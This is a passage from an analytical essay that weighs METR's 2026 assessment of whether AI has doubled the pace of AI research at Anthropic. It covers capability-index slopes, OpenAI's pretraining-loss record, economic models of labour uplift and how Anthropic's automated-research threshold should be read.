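When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making its acceleration look larger than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so including them would make the comparison worse. METR does not settle which explanation is right, and the answer matters a great deal for judging whether progress has doubled.

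METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. So the redacted evidence may strengthen the case, but it is not a measurement clear enough to remove the doubt.

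The assessment's independence was limited in other ways. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

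The estimate was higher than well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This counts in the estimate's favour, because the investigators do not seem to have been trying to confirm what they already believed.

### Why unreleased models change the result

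In spring 2026, the case for acceleration at Anthropic rested largely on one model, Mythos Preview. To Todd, it appeared to represent six months of progress on the AECI in only two months. He thought this might be a fluke, or the result of an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not keep repeating. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large.

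A single outlier can greatly change the estimated slope, as Anthropic's calculations in April showed. The AECI was rising 1.86 times as fast as before if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced days after Mythos Preview, then fell within the margin of error of the old trend.

A one-off jump raises the trend line without changing its slope, whereas under sustained acceleration each new model is further above the old trend than the last. Telling them apart requires scores from models built after the jump, and by autumn Anthropic was keeping some of its newest models private. Mowshowitz explains that the public models' scores alone were still consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores rose too steeply to fit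 that pattern, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

But a jump and a faster slope could both be real. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong used Claude to redraw METR's chart with both. After the jump, the AECI rose at 1.63 times its earlier rate, or 1.69 times if the faster line began ten weeks later to allow for a delay before the model affected research. Both versions also fitted the data well. The commenter guessed that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

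On this evidence, AI progress at Anthropic is more likely than not speeding up, but nobody can yet say that the pace has doubled. An outsider who relied only on released models would have noticed the change later and estimated a smaller speedup.

### When two measures disagree about the same model

The answer can depend heavily on the measure. On METR's chart, Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally, is only 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points from a public model with the same date, presumably Mythos 5. The commenter dprkay calculates that this gap is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. But on CoBench, Anthropic's test of diagnosing research problems, Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points.

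Both results could be accurate. The AECI averages over many skills, so it will barely rise if a model improves mostly at research. CoBench may also be especially sensitive to gains at this level of ability. On the invented scale above, where 10 points equal one unit of ability, a gain of 1.6 points could raise a score from Mythos 5's 50.3% to Model 2's 62.8% if s were about 3.2. Alternatively, the CoBench result may be partly noise.

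A general index such as the AECI is the right tool for measuring overall progress, which is what Anthropic's acceleration route concerns. It is less suited to early warning, because if models first improve at the particular skills that research needs, the AECI might not show the change until those models had helped build their successors.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do this for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of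 each probability, and average the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A token the model gave a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the total, and one it gave 25% adds 1.39. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict and that other techniques mainly harness it, so how fast prediction improves is key to understanding AI progress. He proposes that developers use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards, and acknowledges that publishing the record gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

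OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had held back from training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model, the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the typical probability (geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct token is 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

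In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the calculation. If the recent trend held, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with 2.7 years at the earlier rate.

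This change is striking because loss normally gets harder to reduce. Under the usual scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as labs use more computation, each further reduction of the same size requires multiplying computation by a larger factor than the last. A lab that scaled up at a steady rate should therefore see its loss fall more and more slowly.

But the sevenfold figure doesn't mean that AI progress has become seven times as fast, because nobody has established how much capability a given reduction in loss corresponds to. For the same reason, it isn't comparable with METR's 1.9. The ratio is also large partly because the earlier slope was close to zero. If loss had earlier been falling by 0.03 a year instead of 0.022, the ratio would have been 5.2.

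The earlier slope may also be misleading for technical reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model gives each of two successive tokens a probability of 50%, an average loss of 0.69 per token. If a new tokenizer joins them into one token, the same prediction has a probability of 25% and a loss of 1.39. Larger tokens could therefore have hidden some progress after GPT-4 and made the later break look sharper. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

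Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training computation, because dates don't show whether a model improved through better methods or a larger training run. He also mentions that labs still have to work out how much code to train on. Training on more code could lower the loss on OpenAI's code without an equal gain elsewhere.

OpenAI's recent history offers a more ordinary explanation for the break. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for the previous two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply all the accumulated research and computing power within a few months. gw does not claim to be certain that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless someone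 offers a better one.

The long flat stretch in OpenAI's own record makes gw's account credible. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas if AI research is driving the fall, it should continue or speed up. Data from a few more models could distinguish between these possibilities.

### Why loss and the index tell different stories

Pretraining loss can stay nearly flat while scores on Epoch's capability index (ECI) rise. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same pretraining loss. They scored 125.8 and 152.0 on the ECI. Almost all of that 26-point gain must have come from something other than better prediction, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. OpenAI's loss barely changed in 2024, when progress on the ECI nearly doubled in speed.

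Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress this leaves out, using models with public weights. Among reasoning models with the same base-model loss, the ECI rose 52% as fast as it did for the best public-weight models (confidence interval 35% to 75%). A chart of loss would therefore miss roughly half of the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading private models.

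The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but the ECI and METR's capability index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that in December METR proposed that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they generate while working on a problem. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

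The drop in loss at OpenAI and the steeper AECI trend at Anthropic concern different companies and different stages of training, and each could have an ordinary explanation. They should therefore not be counted as two confirmations of one finding.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Kaplan's account supports this, since he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Better methods must therefore explain most of the acceleration, but people as well as AI can find better methods.

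The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI was an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's models show no speedup in 2024 but show one of about the same size in late 2025, which is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal data. On this account, the pace of progress has doubled once at each company, but it has not doubled twice across the industry, which would have made it four times as fast. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

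This theory would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. The earlier period would already include OpenAI's fast progress after 2024, so the measured acceleration would be smaller. On this theory, the estimate also depends heavily on METR's baseline, because March 2024 to October 2025 was mostly a period of fast progress for the industry but, on nostalgebraist's reading, a slow one for Anthropic before it caught up.

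The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. The AECI began to climb faster around October 2025, but Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development as late as February 2026, according to the company's automation index. In April, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% estimate concerns the acceleration still under way a year later, by which time Claude was leading about a quarter of the work.

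The estimate implies that without AI's contribution, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one, and AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72, which leaves 1.18. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.6. METR calls its judgement substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that its reasons for thinking AI is keeping the pace high are among the redacted material.

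A change in what causes the acceleration is the hardest part to reconcile with the published data. A single straight line fits the AECI fairly well from October 2025 to October 2026. If other factors caused most of the early acceleration and AI causes most of it now, the other factors must have faded at about the rate that AI's contribution grew. This is possible, since the gains from a new training method run out. The alternative dprkay favours is a moderate acceleration that has recently become steeper. It requires less of a coincidence, but the scores are too imprecise to confirm it.

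Some Anthropic staff also attributed the speedup to factors other than AI. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks part of the speedup came from the same research effort producing larger gains, for example through reinforcement learning.

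AI's contribution could still plausibly be growing, because Claude's share of the work rose quickly during 2026 and METR saw far more evidence than it could publish. Whether AI could account for most of a doubling depends partly on how much faster researchers would have to work to produce one.

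## How much faster must researchers work for progress to double?

Published estimates of how fast researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress range from about 3.5 to about 40 times their current speed. All are well above two because faster researchers speed up only part of the process. Improving algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour, so faster labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a smaller factor. Overall AI progress speeds up by less still, because it also has other sources. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, explained this reasoning in November 2026 and concluded that researchers might now have to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress.

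### From overall progress to better algorithms

In Anthropic's 81-fold example, if the lab adds chips at its usual rate, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, rather than the usual three times. Measured in logarithms, algorithmic progress is ln 3, or about 1.1, in a normal year and ln 27, or about 3.3, in the faster one. Algorithmic progress therefore has to be three times as fast.

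This factor depends on how much of AI progress normally comes from algorithms. Call that share s, measured in logarithms. If algorithmic progress goes g times as fast and training compute grows as before, then:

overall pace = s × g + (1 − s)

If algorithms normally supply a share s of all progress, they must improve g = 1 + 1/s times as fast for the overall pace to double. That is three times as fast if they supply half of progress, and 2.5 times if they supply two-thirds. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how large Anthropic's speedup is and how much of it comes from AI. Jared Kaplan has said that algorithms have dominated recent capability gains, which favours the lower part of that range.

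The formula treats training compute and algorithms as separate, but some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run with 100,000 times as much compute four times as efficient. Some apparent algorithmic progress therefore comes from larger training runs, and faster researchers could not speed up that part. Davidson expects the effect to be small because he thinks labs measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time.

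### From better algorithms to faster researchers

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on several inputs:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ L^a × C^(1 − a)

L is research labour, C is experiment compute, and a, which is between 0 and 1, is how much the rate of algorithmic improvement depends on labour. The rate doubles if labour and compute both double, but it rises less than proportionally if only labour increases. If a is 0.5, nine times as much labour makes algorithms improve only three times as fast, because researchers have nine times as many ideas to test on the same chips.

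To find the labour uplift needed for a given speedup in algorithmic progress, raise the speedup to the power 1/a. With a at 0.5, this means squaring it, so Cotra's range of 2 to 3 becomes a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Other values of a give very different answers:

| Speedup needed in algorithmic progress | Labour uplift if a = 0.3 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (algorithms supply all progress) | 10-fold | 4-fold | 2.7-fold |
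| 2.5-fold (algorithms supply two-thirds) | 21-fold | 6.3-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 3-fold (algorithms supply half) | 39-fold | 9-fold | 4.8-fold |

The value of *a* matters most, and it is poorly known. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses 0.55 but describes 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible. If algorithms supply half of progress, the required uplift is eight times as large at 0.3 as at 0.7. Redwood Research also trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold, so the 39-fold figure is especially unreliable. If experiments were a hard limit, extra labour would eventually add almost nothing.

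These figures also assume that experiment compute grows at its usual rate, but a lab with faster researchers has a good reason to give them more chips. With a at 0.5, if the lab had twice the experiment compute it would usually have, a 4.5-fold labour uplift would triple the rate of algorithmic progress. Without the extra compute, tripling it would take a ninefold uplift.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion to AI uplift. On this argument, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. An incentive is weaker evidence than a record of how Anthropic used its chips, but outsiders would need to know its research compute before they could work out labour uplift from the pace of progress.

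### Diminishing returns

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Labs have kept a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. If progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas faster, so research effort has to grow faster to hold the new pace.

Suppose a lab normally has to double its research input (labour and experiment compute combined) every year to keep improving its algorithms threefold a year. To improve them 27-fold a year, it must get through three years' worth of ideas in one, so its research input has to grow eightfold (2 × 2 × 2). Hiring and new chips still only double it each year, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of four. If a is 0.5, labour uplift would have to grow 16-fold a year, or double every three months. A lab that needed ninefold uplift at the start would need 18-fold three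 months later.

At the lower end of Cotra's range, an initial fourfold uplift would have to grow to almost sixfold after three months. She estimates an uplift of roughly tenfold after several months of faster progress at Anthropic. She calls this estimate very uncertain but notes that it is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report. Their reports only weakly support her estimate, because developers have badly overestimated their own speed before and other plausible values of a would have given a very different estimate.

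Cotra means a serial uplift, in which researchers do everything faster, including thinking, reading and talking to each other, as if they had ten days in each calendar day. Ten times as many researchers would help much less, because people have to coordinate and some work must happen in sequence. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much through hiring, however many people it hired.

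Diminishing returns also mean that no fixed level of uplift can permanently double the pace of progress. If uplift rose to the level needed to double it and then stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate.

The debate about recursive self-improvement is mainly about whether AI can keep raising uplift fast enough. In 2025, the research organisation Forethought compared how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort must grow to sustain that improvement, and found that software is probably improving faster. If AI did all the research, better software could therefore add research effort faster than new ideas became harder to find, and progress would keep accelerating even without more chips. Forethought considers fixed computing power a major possible obstacle, and its result applies only to full automation.

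### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked how much labour uplift one can infer from the eightfold rise in code merged per contributor at Anthropic. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

He first assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI has not sped up anything else. A Cobb-Douglas function, this time combining code with other research work, gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2.

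A strict bottleneck gives a lower answer. Suppose every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half of a researcher's time. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, a project takes 56% as long, an uplift of 1.8. Even if coding took no time, researchers could complete only twice as many projects, and would need only twice as much code.

Kwa therefore argues that the eightfold rise rules out a strict bottleneck. He also tested cases between a strict bottleneck and easy substitution, and the estimate hardly changed. If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers would have shifted much of their time away from coding, so they must be coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. Kwa's estimate in this case is 2.75. If the two are very good substitutes, researchers would spend almost all their time coding and would need to code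 only about four times as fast. His estimate in that case is 3.07. The two estimates are close partly because of a mathematical coincidence: the estimate is least sensitive to substitution when output rises about 7.4-fold, which is near the eightfold rise.

The argument assumes that researchers divide their time to best advance research. If code is easy and enjoyable to produce, they may write far more than their projects need. For example, METR staff have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. If three-quarters of Anthropic's code were such surplus, useful code would have only doubled, which is compatible with a strict bottleneck.

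AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by 1.83, the middle of that range, reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. From that figure, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1, using a version of his model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code.

Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 seems reasonable for mid-2026, but it relies heavily on a measure that is easy to inflate. The strict-bottleneck case also still matters for forecasting. If it were even roughly right, faster coding alone could never double AI progress, and AI would have to take over other work too, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

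### The dispute over Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive. It also estimated that the uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold, for productivity gains to double overall progress. Redwood Research doubted both figures, if by productivity Anthropic meant a serial uplift. It guessed that the real uplift was about 1.55-fold and that about 5.3-fold would double progress.

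Redwood Research sets a at 0.55 and assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms. A fourfold labour uplift would then make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. A 1.55-fold uplift would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Anthropic has not published the model behind its estimate. If *a* is 0.3 and half of progress comes from algorithms, the required uplift is 39-fold, almost exactly what Anthropic's statement implies. The company may therefore have assumed that experiment compute limits research much more than Redwood Research thinks. Redwood Research suggests another explanation: the survey mostly captured general impressions, so respondents who reported a fourfold gain did not mean a fourfold serial uplift.

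| Estimate | Main assumptions | Labour uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | a = 0.55; leaves out training compute's share of progress | about 3.5-fold |
| Redwood Research | a = 0.55; two-thirds of progress from algorithms | about 5.3-fold |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research understands its model | a more complex forecasting model | about 8-fold |
| Cotra | a = 0.5; several months of diminishing returns | about 10-fold |
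| Anthropic, April 2026 | unpublished | about 40-fold |

Kwa and Redwood Research use the same formula for research, so their disagreement comes entirely from training compute. Kwa estimates that a 3.5-fold uplift would double the pace of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities as a whole, so Redwood Research's figure is the better one to compare with it. Cotra's estimate is higher mainly because she includes the effect of diminishing returns after the speedup begins. Redwood Research deliberately leaves that effect out and calculates the uplift needed at a single moment.

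### What a survey answer can mean

Suppose researchers correctly report that AI makes them four times as fast, and that two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms. Overall progress would then be about 1.3 times as fast if *a* is 0.3, 1.75 times if *a* is 0.55, and 2.1 times if *a* is 0.7. The same reported speedup could therefore mean a modest acceleration or one that exceeds Anthropic's doubling.

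If the reported fourfold gain is overestimated by as much as gains were in METR's 2025 trial, the true uplift is 2.7-fold, and progress would be only 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast, depending on a. A lab that compared the fourfold gain directly with a twofold threshold for progress would wrongly conclude that it had far exceeded the threshold.

The reverse calculation, from acceleration to labour uplift, is just as uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's estimates for Anthropic imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under Redwood Research's formula, that acceleration would require a labour uplift of about 3.7-fold, before accounting for diminishing returns. Raising a from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the required uplift from about 11-fold to 2.8-fold.

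Surveys could narrow this uncertainty if labs defined uplift more precisely. Redwood Research proposes asking employees how much faster they would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. This differs from asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, since some of that work was worth doing only because AI made it quick. It also differs from asking what share of the work AI does, since AI could do 90% of the work without making researchers anywhere near ten times as fast.

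Redwood Research would rather survey employees who understand these distinctions than a representative sample, and would like an outside party to run the survey. But even a perfect survey would measure only labour uplift. To work out the pace of progress from that, a lab would also need to estimate how much its research depends on experiment compute. It could find some evidence in its own records, for example by checking how much faster its algorithms improved when a team received more chips but no more staff.

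## Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold by late 2026?

By early December 2026, Anthropic had not announced that it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. METR, which had seen a large amount of the company's internal data, thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by mid-July. Published estimates put the company's pace so close to double its old rate that the same data can support either a yes or a no. The answer also depends on which old rate is used for comparison, and Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence that could narrow the estimates.

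### From "not yet" to "may imminently meet"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, describing its models as of 15 July. It judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that this was relative to the pace of work without AI.

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 rated the risk from automated research as low. A security blogger who read it found noticeably less conviction behind that rating than before, and pointed to the saturation of Anthropic's best task-based tests (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The risk rating can be low even if the pace of progress is near the threshold, because Anthropic regards the threshold as a potential early warning of much faster progress.

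Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its Risk Report, which METR could read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". It included the estimate in the public version but left out that sentence.

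METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that pace, a lab would take 371 days to make the progress that previously took two years, missing Anthropic's definition of a doubling by less than a week. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its review, published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. METR judged that the public Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

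The criticism is fair, although Anthropic's public statement did match its central estimate. Because the policy sets the threshold at exactly two, readers need to know that Anthropic considers a figure above two plausible. But METR's 1.97 comes from a single indicator, and Anthropic thought its overall estimate was probably too high, for reasons outsiders cannot examine.

Anthropic's published speedup estimates rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz reports that the company estimated at least 1.5 times in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, and about 1.7 times in the one for a Haiku model. METR's estimate of 1.9 times followed in November.

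In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This is weaker evidence than a finding in a Risk Report would be, because companies have legal reasons to warn investors about events that may never happen. Cotra, who quoted the filing on 6 November, compared METR's findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already, though she had not seen METR's unredacted report.

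Anthropic has since accepted much of METR's account without saying whether it meets the threshold. On 4 December, Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, told a British parliamentary committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, would make the formal decision on the threshold with the chief executive. According to Brinsa, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

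Anthropic's policy requires a new Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed its thresholds. Anthropic should therefore give a formal answer by mid-February 2027.

### How likely is it that the pace had doubled?

METR's main estimate of the acceleration, based on Anthropic's capability index, is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rough calculation, not METR's own, uses this estimate to find the probability that the true figure is above 2.

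The interval is lopsided, since its upper end is much further from 1.9 than its lower end. Acceleration is a ratio, so it makes sense to work with logarithms and assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on that scale. The chance of exceeding 2 is then:

P(acceleration > 2) = 1 − Φ((ln 2 − ln m) / σ)

Here m is the centre of the curve, σ is its width, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The answer depends on how one handles the lopsidedness:

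| Treatment of the interval | Centre | Width | Chance that the true figure exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the estimate as the centre, with equal uncertainty on both sides | 1.9 | 0.159 | 37% |
| Keep the estimate as the centre, with more uncertainty above it than below | 1.9 | 0.198 above the centre | 40% |
| Move the centre to the middle of the interval | 2.05 | 0.159 | 56% |

So the chance that the pace has doubled is between a little over a third and a little over a half. The best single estimate is that it has not yet doubled, but it is plausible that it has, and the index does not settle the question.

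Whether Anthropic must treat the threshold as crossed then depends on the burden of proof. Its 2025 policy required it to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise, which it could hardly have done given a 40% chance that the pace had doubled. Under the current policy, the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is, and a 40% chance does not oblige the company to make that determination.

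The calculation leaves out important uncertainties. Brinsa notes that METR's interval covers the error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. If there is a 25% chance that the pace has risen much less than the main estimate suggests, the chance of a doubling falls to between 28% and 42%.

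METR also had evidence beyond the index. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but some disagreed. The team said a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The midpoint of that range is 1.97 on a logarithmic scale, so METR's overall judgement is also consistent with roughly even odds that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

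### Double compared with what?

Anthropic's policy counts the pace of progress as doubled only if it is twice both the fastest extended rate Anthropic has observed without significant AI contributions and the rate it would expect now without them. Chan and Huamani report METR's finding that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. This historical comparison closely resembles the policy's definition but does not exactly match either baseline.

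METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025 as the historical rate. That period includes at least three generations of Claude models, as the policy requires, but progress may have been faster during part of it. If Anthropic used the fastest three generations instead, the acceleration would be smaller.

Anthropic also doesn't specify whether it means the fastest progress at Anthropic or anywhere in the industry. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, so industry-wide progress would probably still be well short of double the earlier rate. Counting only Anthropic's progress seems more natural for a policy about its own models, but the result then depends on whether the company was unusually slow before late 2025.

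The answer also depends on when AI's contributions became significant. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025. If Anthropic decided that AI contributed little until spring 2026, it could count Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as three generations of fast progress without significant AI help. Progress would then have to reach double that faster rate to cross the threshold. Such a late date would be hard to defend, because staff surveyed in February already thought AI had doubled their productivity, but Anthropic has not published a date that would rule it out.

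The comparison with today's rate without AI is even harder to meet. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, so the pace would still be somewhat above the old rate without it. If A is the current pace as a multiple of the old rate, the pace without AI would be 1 + 0.2(A − 1). To be double that, the current pace would have to satisfy:

A = 2 × [1 + 0.2(A − 1)], which gives A ≈ 2.67

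METR's central estimate of 1.9 is well below the required 2.67. Under the three treatments in the table, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2.67 is only 2% to 5%. The required multiple would be 2.25 if AI's share were 90%, and 2 if AI caused the whole acceleration. The calculation shows that doubling the old pace isn't enough if people and other factors caused part of the increase. It does not show that Anthropic is below the threshold, because METR's 80% is, as METR stresses, an uncertain guess.

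Anthropic may instead have meant progress twice as fast as it would have forecast from earlier trends. This reading is more lenient because other causes of the increase would not raise the required rate. It would also explain why the policy separately asks whether automation plausibly caused much of the doubling. That question would be nearly redundant if progress already had to be twice as fast as it would be without AI.

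However, the policy's history favours the strict reading. In July, Anthropic kept the comparison with progress without AI and added the historical one, which suggests that it wanted both effects to be present. Cotra's summary of the threshold includes only the comparison with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, which makes her conclusion easier to reach.

METR's finding is also hard to apply to Anthropic's threshold because it covers well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade, while Anthropic's policy refers to aggregate capabilities. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. If models are improving twice as fast as before at coding but not at choosing research directions, their aggregate capabilities may not be improving twice as fast.

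### Expectations and causes

The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has already observed. This is the best argument that the company had met the threshold by November. It had told investors that it "may" imminently meet the threshold, and METR had found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration. The policy sets no time limit or minimum probability for the expected doubling, so Anthropic could say that "may" falls short of "expect". But if it privately thought a doubling was more likely than not within the next few months, the plain wording would require it to treat the pace condition as met.

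The causal condition is the easiest to satisfy, because it requires only that AI plausibly made a substantial contribution, and METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration. White's letter lists this finding among the conclusions that Anthropic broadly accepts. Brinsa reports that the company's staff had no consensus on AI's share of the acceleration, but their disagreement doesn't make a substantial contribution implausible.

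The threshold also requires Anthropic to think that the trend, if it continues, is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Brinsa describes METR's account as mainly about AI helping people with their research, with early signs of more autonomous work. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. If each new model helps them test more ideas, progress could keep speeding up. But running more experiments might also bring smaller and smaller gains, and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is redacted.

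The public evidence that AI is a cause is therefore stronger than the evidence for the required pace. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable if one considers only the historical comparison and accepts METR's overall judgement. If the comparison with progress without AI is read strictly, Anthropic had probably not yet crossed the threshold in October, unless it already expected to.

### What outsiders could check

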